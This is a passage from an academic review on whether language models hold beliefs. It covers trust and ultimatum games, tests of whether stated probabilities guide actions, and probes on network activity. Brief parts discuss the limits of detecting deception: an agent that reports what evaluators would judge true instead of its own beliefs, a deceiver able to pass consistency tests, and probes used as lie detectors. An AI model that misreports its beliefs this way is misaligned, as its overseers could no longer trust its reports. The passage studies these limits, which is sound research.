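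Heyes and Dickinson also explain why the test has to use unusual situations. Evolution has fitted animals to their natural surroundings, so even unthinking behaviour looks rational there. Training likewise fits a policy to the situations it was trained in. The truster in an earlier example gave a stranger a 0.4 chance of sharing, then raised it to 0.7 when she heard that he had shared yesterday. If she then learns that somebody made the story up, her belief should return to 0.4 and she should stay out. A policy that had merely learned to trust after hearing such stories would still trust him.

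Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, build this kind of change into their definition of an agent, which is a mapping from changes in the environment to policies. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements and then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If the system is capable, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is. To do this, the system needs some way to learn about the jam. A network with fixed weights and no input for such news would keep repeating the reading, and we would learn mainly about its inputs from that failure.

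Xie, Chen and colleagues' trust game without returns comes close to this test, since sending money could no longer bring any back. GPT-4 sent only slightly less than before. But as with the rats, the experimenters may have changed a result that mattered little to its choice. A generous player who knew that nothing would come back might also have kept sending.

### Do language models qualify?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) assess language models against several theories of representation. They find good evidence that models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the models write. They also find evidence that models reason with these states in recognisable ways, and that relations between the states mirror relations between things, such as similarities between colours. They argue that training selected the states for these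 roles, as some theories require.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence that models do. An agent that splits a task into parts, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail is easy to describe as having beliefs about the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user sets the agent's goals, that each session typically starts without memories of earlier ones, and that the agent's behaviour may come from a mix of tendencies with no unified set of goals behind them.

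Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) that included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behaviour suggests that models can use game theory. That seems generous. A player who has just been the responder may have a better idea of what a responder will accept, but the earlier game could also have influenced the model simply by putting different numbers in its context.

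They think the most serious threat is that a small change of wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. But if every rewording can create a new agent, inconsistent answers never count against belief. And if what the model says doesn't always match its stable beliefs, we need other evidence of them.

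Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief given strong evidence against it. This raises another objection, because a model's weights don't change during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do revise what they hold in context. If so, a model's view of a particular partner could be a belief, while the assumptions about people in its weights might be representations that no conversation can revise.

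Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, since researchers can inspect all of a model's internals but have only limited evidence from its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal findings can't show that a state is a belief unless we also know how the system behaves in many contexts. One reason is that the state could be an acceptance, which is something the agent treats as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Acceptances influence behaviour, cohere with one another and occur in many domains, so they can meet much the same conditions as beliefs.

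Beliefs follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. Suppose we multiply every payoff in the trust game by 100 and give the truster no new information about the trustee. Her belief should stay at 0.6. If the state that the probe reads as 0.6 drops to 0.3, it may be an acceptance. We would have to check the state as well as her move, because people are often more cautious with large sums, and her choice could change even if her belief did not. We also can't tell from a single probe whether a model has one belief or several fragments that come up in different contexts.

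Friedman and Duede compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only part of it. When they tested these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

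Their argument against relying on probes alone is convincing, but it doesn't show that behavioural evidence is enough. Friedl and colleagues prove that developers who train an agent using only feedback on its behaviour can't be certain that it will report its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that says what its evaluators would judge to be true can get the same feedback as an honest one. Behavioural evidence can therefore leave two explanations that only internal evidence might separate, and vice versa.

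### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids much of this dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system with the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that interpretationists define belief in exactly this way. But Chalmers only stipulates what the new term means, so a representationalist can use it without accepting a controversial theory.

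A quasi-belief is therefore much like an as-if belief, except that the behaviour includes conversation. The term is a convenient way to say that a model acts as though its partner will return the money. But we can't use it to distinguish the guilt-averse trustee from a rule long enough to always produce the same behaviour, because both would have the same quasi-beliefs.

Philosophers also disagree about who has the belief. Chalmers attributes it to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the view that the characters models simulate could have minds. Jonathan Birch thinks these characters are projections in the user's mind, because several models may help to produce one character in a single conversation.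 The question matters for experiments like the one by Xie, Chen and colleagues, in which models played invented people. An expectation of being repaid might belong to the invented person and disappear with the conversation, or it might be in the weights and affect every character the model plays.

### Five cases

The table applies these standards to five systems. "Narrow" dispositionalism is the version that leaves out feelings. On Schwitzgebel's version, all five systems are at best borderline cases of belief unless they have conscious experience.

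| System and possible belief | Representationalism | Narrow dispositionalism | Interpretationism | Four conditions | Action changes when its result changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: the room is cold | no, its state plays no part in reasoning | yes, on loose versions | no, its mechanism explains as much | accuracy and use | no |
| Tit-for-tat: the partner will cooperate | no, it stores a past move | only if it has suitable goals | no, one rule explains everything | use, and accuracy with steady partners | no |
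| Perfect lookup table: the partner will share | no, it stores only moves | yes, if behaviour is enough | probably yes | no separate state to assess | yes, if the table covers the change |
| Poker program: the opponent has a strong card | yes | yes, within poker | yes, within poker | all but uniformity, if the opponent plays as assumed | yes, if its planner has the new rules |
| Language model: the partner will return money | possible, but needs internal evidence | open, because wording matters | often, within one conversation | open | only slightly, for GPT-4 |

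If we connect the thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it will keep the cooler running as the room gets colder. Tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move, would likewise go on copying even if its partner started cooperating only with players who had just defected.

The lookup table lists the best move for every possible history, including histories in which the rules change. The theories disagree about this case most because the table behaves exactly like an ideal player but has nothing inside that represents its partner. Anyone sure that the table has no beliefs has a reason to reject any purely behavioural theory. An interpretationist might reply that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about an object that nobody could build. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are about a million possible histories after ten rounds and more than 10⁶⁰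 after a hundred. A real network that plays well in long games it has never seen must use a more compact method than looking up each history, though that method needn't involve a belief about its partner.

The poker program does well in every column because its designers gave it a probability for each hidden card and made it use those probabilities. The language model is harder to judge because nobody designed a place in it to store expectations, so researchers have to find out whether it has any.

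### How game theory's standard differs

Game theorists require some things that these philosophers don't. You can believe that somebody will share without a particular probability in mind, but the truster needs a *p*, or at least a range narrow enough to settle her choice. Her probabilities must also change correctly. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an observer may read a system's internal states as beliefs only if each new state stands for the result of applying Bayes' rule to the previous one. Herrmann and Levinstein omit such requirements, partly because philosophers disagree about whether even rational people must meet them.

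Game-theoretic models can also require beliefs about other players' beliefs. None of the philosophical theories implies that someone with a belief about the world must have these, but a player with a type in Harsanyi's sense has an infinite hierarchy of them. A guilt-averse trustee needs at least the second level, an estimate of what the truster expects. A network could meet all four conditions for its forecast of the truster's move and still lack that estimate.

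In other ways game theory requires less of a belief. A player's belief can be wrong about something obvious, as when a truster with a belief of 0.6 faces a partner who always grabs. It can also be very narrow. A fictitious player's belief comes only from counts of its opponent's moves. The player couldn't apply that belief to anything else, and a philosopher who expects beliefs to combine in reasoning might not call it a belief.

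## Do a language model's stated beliefs guide its actions?

A language model that plays the truster can also estimate how likely the trustee is to share. But the model generates both the estimate and its move as text, and could produce either one without being influenced by the other. The two are hard to compare in people, because whichever comes first can affect the second. A model can give its estimate in one conversation and make its move in another, starting from the same information each time, so that neither affects the other.

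Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used separate conversations to test whether a model acts as though it held the probability it states. They assumed only that the model is nearly rational, not that it cares about money or a score. By this they mean that it sets its action probabilities to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those probabilities. The penalty can keep it from taking the best action every time. One such penalty gives the logit rule of stochastic fictitious play. Another describes an agent that gives up some utility to stay close to a default policy, as language models often do in training. Utility can depend on the action and the truth, but not on what the model has just read. Without that restriction, as we saw, any policy has a trivial explanation.

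### Two tests of a stated belief

Suppose a model plays the truster with 100 partners who have already decided what to do, and it gives each of them a probability of 0.4 of sharing. It trusts 50 of them. If its choices depend on the partners only through that 0.4, the 50 it trusts should be no more likely to share than the others. Suppose we find this instead:

| | Would share | Would grab |
|---|---|---|
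| Model trusted | 30 | 20 |
| Model stayed out | 10 | 40 |

The model's choices now help us predict what its partners will do, although it stated the same probability for all of them. The choices seem to reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. A truster who wanted only money, and who actually gave the first group a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, would make the same choices.

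The independence test therefore requires that, once we know the stated belief, also knowing the action doesn't help us predict the truth. The belief doesn't have to be accurate. If only 20 of the partners would have shared, ten in each group, the model would have been far too optimistic but would still have passed.

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes, so Yamin and colleagues add a monotonicity test. With two actions, the probability of trusting must rise steadily with the stated probability of sharing. (It may also fall steadily, since the tests don't rule out a model that hopes to be cheated.) With three actions, each action gets a number for how much more valuable it is when the answer is yes than when it is no. The average of these numbers, weighted by how often the model takes each action, must rise with the stated belief. Here is an invented example from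 medical diagnosis, with 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it:

| Stated probability of disease | Rules it out | Defers | Diagnoses it | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| middling | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| high | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

Nobody knows the right numbers for a language model, so the researchers search for any set of values between 0 and 1 that makes the average rise from each row to the next. They score the model by the smallest increase in the average between neighbouring rows, which is 0.4 here.

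Yamin and colleagues prove that these tests are as strong as possible without further assumptions about utility. The stated beliefs, actions and true answers pass both tests exactly when some nearly rational agent holding the stated beliefs could have produced them. But an agent with other beliefs might have produced them too. Suppose a model halves every probability before reporting it. Its actions still depend only on the reported number and shift steadily with it, so it passes both tests without stating what it believes. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

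### Results from diagnosis tasks

The tests covered four medical questions, with 200 cases for each and five repetitions. Two sets of cases came from real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and colic in children, came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. The models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025 and now well behind the best models.

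| Model | Average fall in prediction error when the action is added | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. The middle column gives the size of each failure, measured by how much adding the model's action to its stated probability improves predictions of the true diagnosis. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight combinations. It was largest, at about 30 per cent, for Llama on diabetes, where the other three models showed less than 1 per cent. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations, and in six more the choices did not clearly move either way. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly moved in the wrong direction.

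Independence could have failed even if the models reported their estimates honestly. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probability typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose a model forms a new estimate in each conversation, and for the same partner it arrives at 0.3 when asked for a number and 0.6 when asked for a move. The move then reflects a second estimate, and two noisy estimates together predict the truth better than one. Asking in separate conversations keeps the question from affecting the choice, but it may also make a model look less consistent than it is.

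Llama's reported probabilities also moved by about 0.22 when the prompt announced that they would be scored by squared error, more than twice as much as they moved between repetitions. This scoring rule gives an honest reporter no reason to change her answer. The other models' answers moved about as much as they did between repetitions.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the rules of probability. A patient's overall risk, for example, should equal the average of the risks with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. All the models made sizeable errors, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can apparently act fairly consistently on its probabilities even if they break these rules.

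### When the player cares about beliefs

These proofs assume that an agent's payoffs depend only on what is true. In a psychological game, a player's payoffs also depend on what people believe, so she can fail the tests even if she holds the belief she states and it guides everything she does.

Suppose someone who enjoys suspense is deciding whether to stay up for the end of a match. If her team wins with probability *p*, watching is worth 4*p*(1 − *p*) to her, and going to bed is worth 0.75. Watching is worth more only when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, her probability of watching therefore goes up and then down, so she fails the monotonicity test.

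No ordinary utility could produce this pattern. With an ordinary utility, watching would have one value if her team wins and another if it loses, so its expected value would be a straight line in *p*. The same is true of going to bed. Two straight lines cross at most once, so her preference could switch at most once as *p* rises. With three options, however, an ordinary utility can produce a peak in the middle. In the invented diagnosis table, for example, deferring was most common at middling probabilities, and that table passed.

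The viewer still passes the independence test, because her choice depends on the match only through *p*. Yamin and colleagues prove in an appendix that independence doesn't need expected utility. It holds whenever the value of each action depends on the case only through the agent's belief. They apply this result to people who exaggerate small probabilities, but it also applies to people who enjoy suspense. If a model passes the independence test but fails the monotonicity test, we should therefore consider whether its preferences might explain the failure before concluding that its stated belief doesn't guide its actions.

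We can also test for guilt if we ask the trustee about the truster's belief. If his sensitivity is 1, a guilt-averse trustee values grabbing at 14 − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability the truster gave to his sharing. This is an ordinary utility that depends on his action and an unknown fact, which here is *p*. We can ask him for his estimate *q*, get *p* from the truster and run both tests. Among cases with the same *q*, his choice should not help predict *p*. His probability of sharing should rise with *q* if he is guilt-averse and fall if he is reciprocal, since values are linear in *q* under both motives.

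The harder case is a player whose choice depends on both a first-order and a second-order belief. The earlier truster with 100 partners becomes such a player if 50 of them have written "I'm counting on you." She believes that every partner has a 0.4 chance of sharing, so trusting any of them is worth 4 to her. Staying out is normally worth 5, so she doesn't trust the partners who wrote nothing. But she thinks the 50 writers expect to be trusted, and disappointing one of them would lower her payoff by 2. Staying out is therefore worth only 3 with the writers, so she trusts them.

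If 30 of the writers would share and only 10 of the others would, she produces exactly the table that seemed to show a model concealing what it knew, even though she honestly gave every partner a 0.4 probability of sharing. She failed to use the message as evidence about its sender. If 0.4 had been the correct probability for each partner given everything she had seen, the message could not have helped to predict who would share, and she would have passed. So leaving out a second-order belief does harm only when the first-order belief differs from the true posterior, which it usually does.

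The remedy is to ask her for both beliefs. She always makes the same choice with partners about whom she gives the same pair of answers, so her action adds no information beyond those answers. This excuse hardly applies to the diagnosis tasks, where the model had no partner to disappoint, but it would be a serious possibility in a trust game.

### Bets and hidden roles

Bets offer a cruder test. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should buy a bet on it at even odds, and certainly should not bet against it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models bet in the direction of their beliefs and reported that beliefs and actions were inconsistent. A dislike of risk could explain why a model refuses to bet, but not why it bets on the wrong side. That would be rational only if money were worth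 much more to the model when the event fails, as it is for the bettors in the discussion of Savage.

Newer models do much better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects. The model had to give a probability in some form for three of the questions and make a decision for the other 13. Smolin and Wilder treated all the answers as noisy readings of one hidden number, inferred that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This method doesn't rely on a single report from a single conversation.

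One subject was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read a transcript as one player would have seen it and estimated the probability that another player was a werewolf. In other conversations, it decided whether to vote that player out or accept a bet.

Across the three subjects, the predictions for the most capable models ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined. The capable models came close to passing the independence test when Smolin and Wilder used the inferred number instead of a single report.

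They also presented the same decision in three ways, and in each the model should act if the probability is above 1/3. In the first, the model could take a bet that wins two points or loses one. In the second, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they told the model to act above 33.3 per cent. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to act in the other two versions. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

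To test how much a model's stated belief depends on the particular conversation, Smolin and Wilder had two older models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per subject. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning, which supports the suspicion that Yamin and colleagues missed some consistency by using separate conversations.

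This is the best evidence so far that a capable model's stated beliefs about another player match its decisions. But the beliefs concern a fixed fact, the other player's assigned role. No question was about what that player believed, and the models advised on single decisions instead of playing a whole game. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A single number that predicts the models' answers is an as-if belief, though this one has been tested unusually well.

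### Responding to an opponent

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had models play four games against opponents. In one, two players each ask for a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. Each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. A "level-0" player doesn't think about the opponent and asks for 70. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 68, a level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

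The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Another model read their written reasoning, without seeing their moves, and extracted what they expected the opponent to do. Zhang and Sarkar call a move consistent if it is a best response to that expectation.

When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, stated expectations and moves implied almost the same depth at every level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached exactly the right level in only 41 to 54 per cent of trials, depending on the game, but came within one level in at least 91 per cent. It tended to underestimate deeper opponents by one step and then respond correctly to that mistaken belief, which is all game theory requires of a player. Zhang and Sarkar do not report an overall rate of best responses, so the model cannot be compared with people, who chose best responses 63 to 75 per cent of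 the time in most of the experiments described earlier.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For deeper opponents, the prompt named the level and explained how each level responds to the one below, so the models had little to work out about the opponent beyond the arithmetic. The models also stated the belief and chose the move in the same piece of reasoning. A model is unlikely to submit anything but 58 after writing that the opponent will ask for 60 and that 58 is therefore best. Zhang and Sarkar call the agreement an upper estimate because they had to leave out trials where the depth of the belief or the move was unclear.

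In another version, the models received no description and could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves. They identified the deepest opponents, who mostly asked for 52, almost perfectly. But in 64 of 80 trials against these opponents, the models asked for 70 instead of undercutting with 50, the move Zhang and Sarkar score as correct.

This may have been the better choice, even though it looks like a failure to act on a belief. The past moves came from a formula that adds noise, and even at the lowest noise setting, an opponent of this kind asks for 52 only about 76 per cent of the time. Against such an opponent, a request for 50 would earn 50 + 0.76 × 24 = 68.2 on average, while a request for 70 earns 70 for certain. Against opponents one level shallower, undercutting is still better, earning about 72 on average. A check that reduces a belief to one expected move can therefore misclassify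 a sensible response as inconsistent.

The models sometimes wrote down second-order beliefs too, such as what the opponent expected them to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 6 per cent of these trials and DeepSeek v4 Pro in 66 per cent. All four models were more accurate when they did. DeepSeek's accuracy was 21 per cent with such reasoning and 10 per cent without it. The second-order beliefs may not have caused the better moves, since a model may reason this way more often when the game is easier.

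An older study of the trust game found a much weaker link between stated beliefs and actions, though it asked about a different kind of belief. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. They asked each model how traits such as age or openness affect the amount a truster sends, then had it play the truster as each of 50 invented people. They compared the order the model predicted, for example from the most to the least generous age group, with the order in its own play. They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means the orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

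| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in general, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust in general, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

These are medians over nine traits, and they are rough, since a trait with only two values can score only 1 or −1. Explaining the game before asking did not help overall. All three models correctly predicted how openness would order the amounts, but when they predicted dollar amounts, their estimates of the share of variation explained by openness were off by more than 50 percentage points. The models also forecast their own moves in repeated games less accurately the further ahead they predicted.

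Mannekote and colleagues measured how well a model predicts its own role-play. A truster can act on a belief about the trustee without being able to predict her own generosity or that of older people. Their results therefore give researchers a reason to distrust simulated people, but don't show whether the models acted on what they expected to get back.

### Training agents to act on what they write

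Training may be able to teach a model to act on its stated beliefs. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tried this with three small models, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts one cup at a time and can answer at any point. Before each action, it lists the answers it still considers possible. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, it should list cups 2 and 4 and lift another cup. Untrained models often listed more than one possible answer and then guessed anyway.

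An ordinary reward for correct answers would go to half of these guesses. The simulator contains the rules of the task, so it can calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each action according to how likely a planner using those probabilities would be to choose it. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, and guessing scores −7.42 even if the guess is right. The reward does not depend on what the agent wrote in its line.

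All three models became more accurate on all three sets of tasks, two of which they had not seen in training, with an average gain of 17 percentage points. Sin and colleagues also looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line still listed several answers. The untrained models answered on 3 to 68 per cent of these turns, depending on the model and the tasks, and the trained models on 0.1 to 2.2 per cent.

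This training doesn't seem to have created a belief. On the training tasks, the untrained models' lines were already exactly right on 47 to 48 per cent of turns. After training, the figure was 60 per cent for one model but 41 and 46 per cent for the other two. Training mainly changed the connection between the line and the decision to answer.

It is harder to tell whether the line stating the agent's belief guides its decision. Each training update makes the whole turn more likely, including the line, so the agent may have learned either to consult its line or to write lines that suit its actions. The line and the action could also both come from an estimate inside the network. On the tasks with cups and similar objects, Sin and colleagues attribute 53 to 83 per cent of the fall in early answers to agents acting differently after the same kind of line, but they calculated this from lines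 the agents had written themselves. A more direct test would be to replace "cups 2, 4" with "cup 4" just before the agent acts and see whether it answers.

Requiring untrained models to write a line stating their beliefs raised their accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Rutström and Wilcox similarly found that asking people for their beliefs could change how they played. These results are some evidence that asking for a belief has an effect, but they don't show that the agent acts on the belief it states.

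Yamin and colleagues' independence test suggests comparing turns on which the agent's line is similar but the evidence differs. When the trained Qwen3-VL-4B's line named a single answer, the agent gave an answer on 66 per cent of turns if the evidence left only one possibility, and on 32 per cent if it left several. Its actions therefore seem to reflect information that its line leaves out. But on the tasks with cups and similar objects, pooled over the three models, the two rates were almost identical at 79 per cent, so the gap may come from mixing different kinds of task.

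A version that Sin and colleagues also rewarded for accurate lines answered on 98 and 95 per cent of these turns. Its actions followed its line almost perfectly, whether or not the evidence supported the line. Its lines were exactly right more often, but it was no more accurate overall. Rewarding only the line left accuracy unchanged on the training tasks and lowered it on the others. Training can therefore make an agent's reports more accurate and more consistent with its actions without making it better at deciding when it knows enough.

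These beliefs are about hidden objects, and a line that lists possible answers can't express a probability such as 0.6. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate exactly what the evidence supports. To train a trustee in the same way, the simulator would have to calculate how each message and past move changes what the truster expects. That is possible if the truster is a simple program, but not if she is a person.

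## Can a belief be found inside the network?

In the cup task, an estimate inside the network could have produced both the line an agent wrote and the answer it gave. Researchers usually look for such an estimate by training a probe on the network's activity.

### How a probe works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Suppose we run this model as the truster in 1,000 games and record the list at one layer just before each move. We label each list 1 if the partner has already decided to share and 0 if he has decided to grab.

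A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a probe that subtracts the average list from the list, multiplies each resulting number by its weight and adds up the products. If the total is *z*, the probe's estimate is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, if the list had only two numbers, the weights were 1.5 and −0.5, and subtracting the average left 1 and 0.2, then *z* would be 1.4 and the estimate would be 0.80. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible and leaves the language model unchanged.

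If the probe predicts well, the activity contains information about what the partner will do. But decoding alone can't show whether the network uses that information, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. For example, the prompt may list the partner's last ten moves, and the activity may contain a copy of that list. The probe could then count the shares from that copy, even if the network never counted them and chose its move by some other rule.

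### Controls

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels on 1,000 examples, even ones chosen by coin toss. Researchers therefore test it on held-out examples, where a probe that only memorised its training examples will fail.

A more powerful probe might predict correctly by doing the task itself rather than by reading the answer from the network. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a fairly powerful probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. It was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a linear probe. The researchers also trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This check is weak, because no probe trained on random labels could predict new answers, even if it were capable of doing the task itself. Keeping the probe simple is a better safeguard.

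Another control is to train a probe on the raw input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple features of the input can achieve the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. A probe on the network's activity tells us something new only if it scores above the floor. Garg calculated floors for several well-known results:

| What the probe predicts | Floor from the input | Probe on the activity |
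|---|---|---|
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: own disc, opponent's disc or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and social status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The first two rows concern a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip discs already on the board. The floor is a baseline that predicts each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring flips. A linear probe for black and white does worse than the floor, but a probe for "own" and "opponent's" does much better. The network therefore seems to keep track of the flips, with each disc's colour encoded relative to the player whose turn it is.

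The last row comes closest to a belief about another person. Researchers had reported that a language model represents its user's attributes, but a classifier that only counts short sequences of words in the conversation does about as well. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attributes. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

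A low probe score can also mislead, because the data may limit how high the score can go. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data with larger random error. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the networks were still recovering about the same share of what could be known from the data.

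The labels used to train a probe can also be ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe trained only on cases where the truth coincided with the answer the model was supposed to give. The probe failed when the two differed, but the model's activity still encoded the truth, and a probe trained on mixed cases recovered it perfectly. Similarly, if a model in the trust game trusts exactly those partners who share, a probe trained to detect "he will share" may instead be detecting "I am going to trust him".

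### Probes for truth

Much of what researchers know about these problems comes from attempts to find out whether a model takes a statement to be true. One example is the early probe that failed on sentences containing "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained it on LLaMA 30B's activity for statements without negation, and it correctly classified only 37 to 41 per cent of negated scientific facts, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

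A probe that scores well below one half may be detecting whether two names belong together. Such a probe will accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Australia", but it will also reject "Paris is not in Australia", which is true. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. The early-layer pattern can't fully explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, though of an older model.

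Poulis and colleagues also found limits that more training on negation wouldn't remove. Probes worked best when the model only had to recall facts, and they transferred poorly to statements that required arithmetic or counting how many of five cities were in Germany. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probe found. Forecasting what a partner will do usually requires reasoning from evidence, so it is more like the counting task than recall.

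Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions using probes trained on the main activity and on single attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and moving the activity along the probe's direction reliably changed their behavior, as the use condition requires. Probes trained on varied subjects found consistent directions across them. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as those that define a belief by a fairly undemanding role.

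This is a large advance on 2023. But moderate coherence is a bigger problem for game theory than for those accounts, because a truster can't compare expected utilities properly if the probabilities she assigns to sharing and grabbing don't add up to 1. The direction also may not represent truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Steering might not settle this, because making a statement seem more likely could also change a model's behaviour. And a model could distinguish true statements from false ones without estimating what a particular partner will do.

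### Reading beliefs about opponents

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks for such estimates in the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game. In the first, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the model's opponent chooses A with the same probability in every round. The second is a poker game with three players and 20 cards. The third is The Chameleon, in which all but one player know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

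Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the activity just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model for the same hidden facts in words:

| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated A/B game | opponent's probability of each action | decoded |
| A/B game before the first round | the Nash equilibrium | decoded |
| Poker | opponent's card | decoded |
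| The Chameleon | who the chameleon is | decoded |
| The Chameleon | the secret word | stated |

They could not train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they compared the model's activity with its representations of the candidate words. This difference in method may explain the exception.

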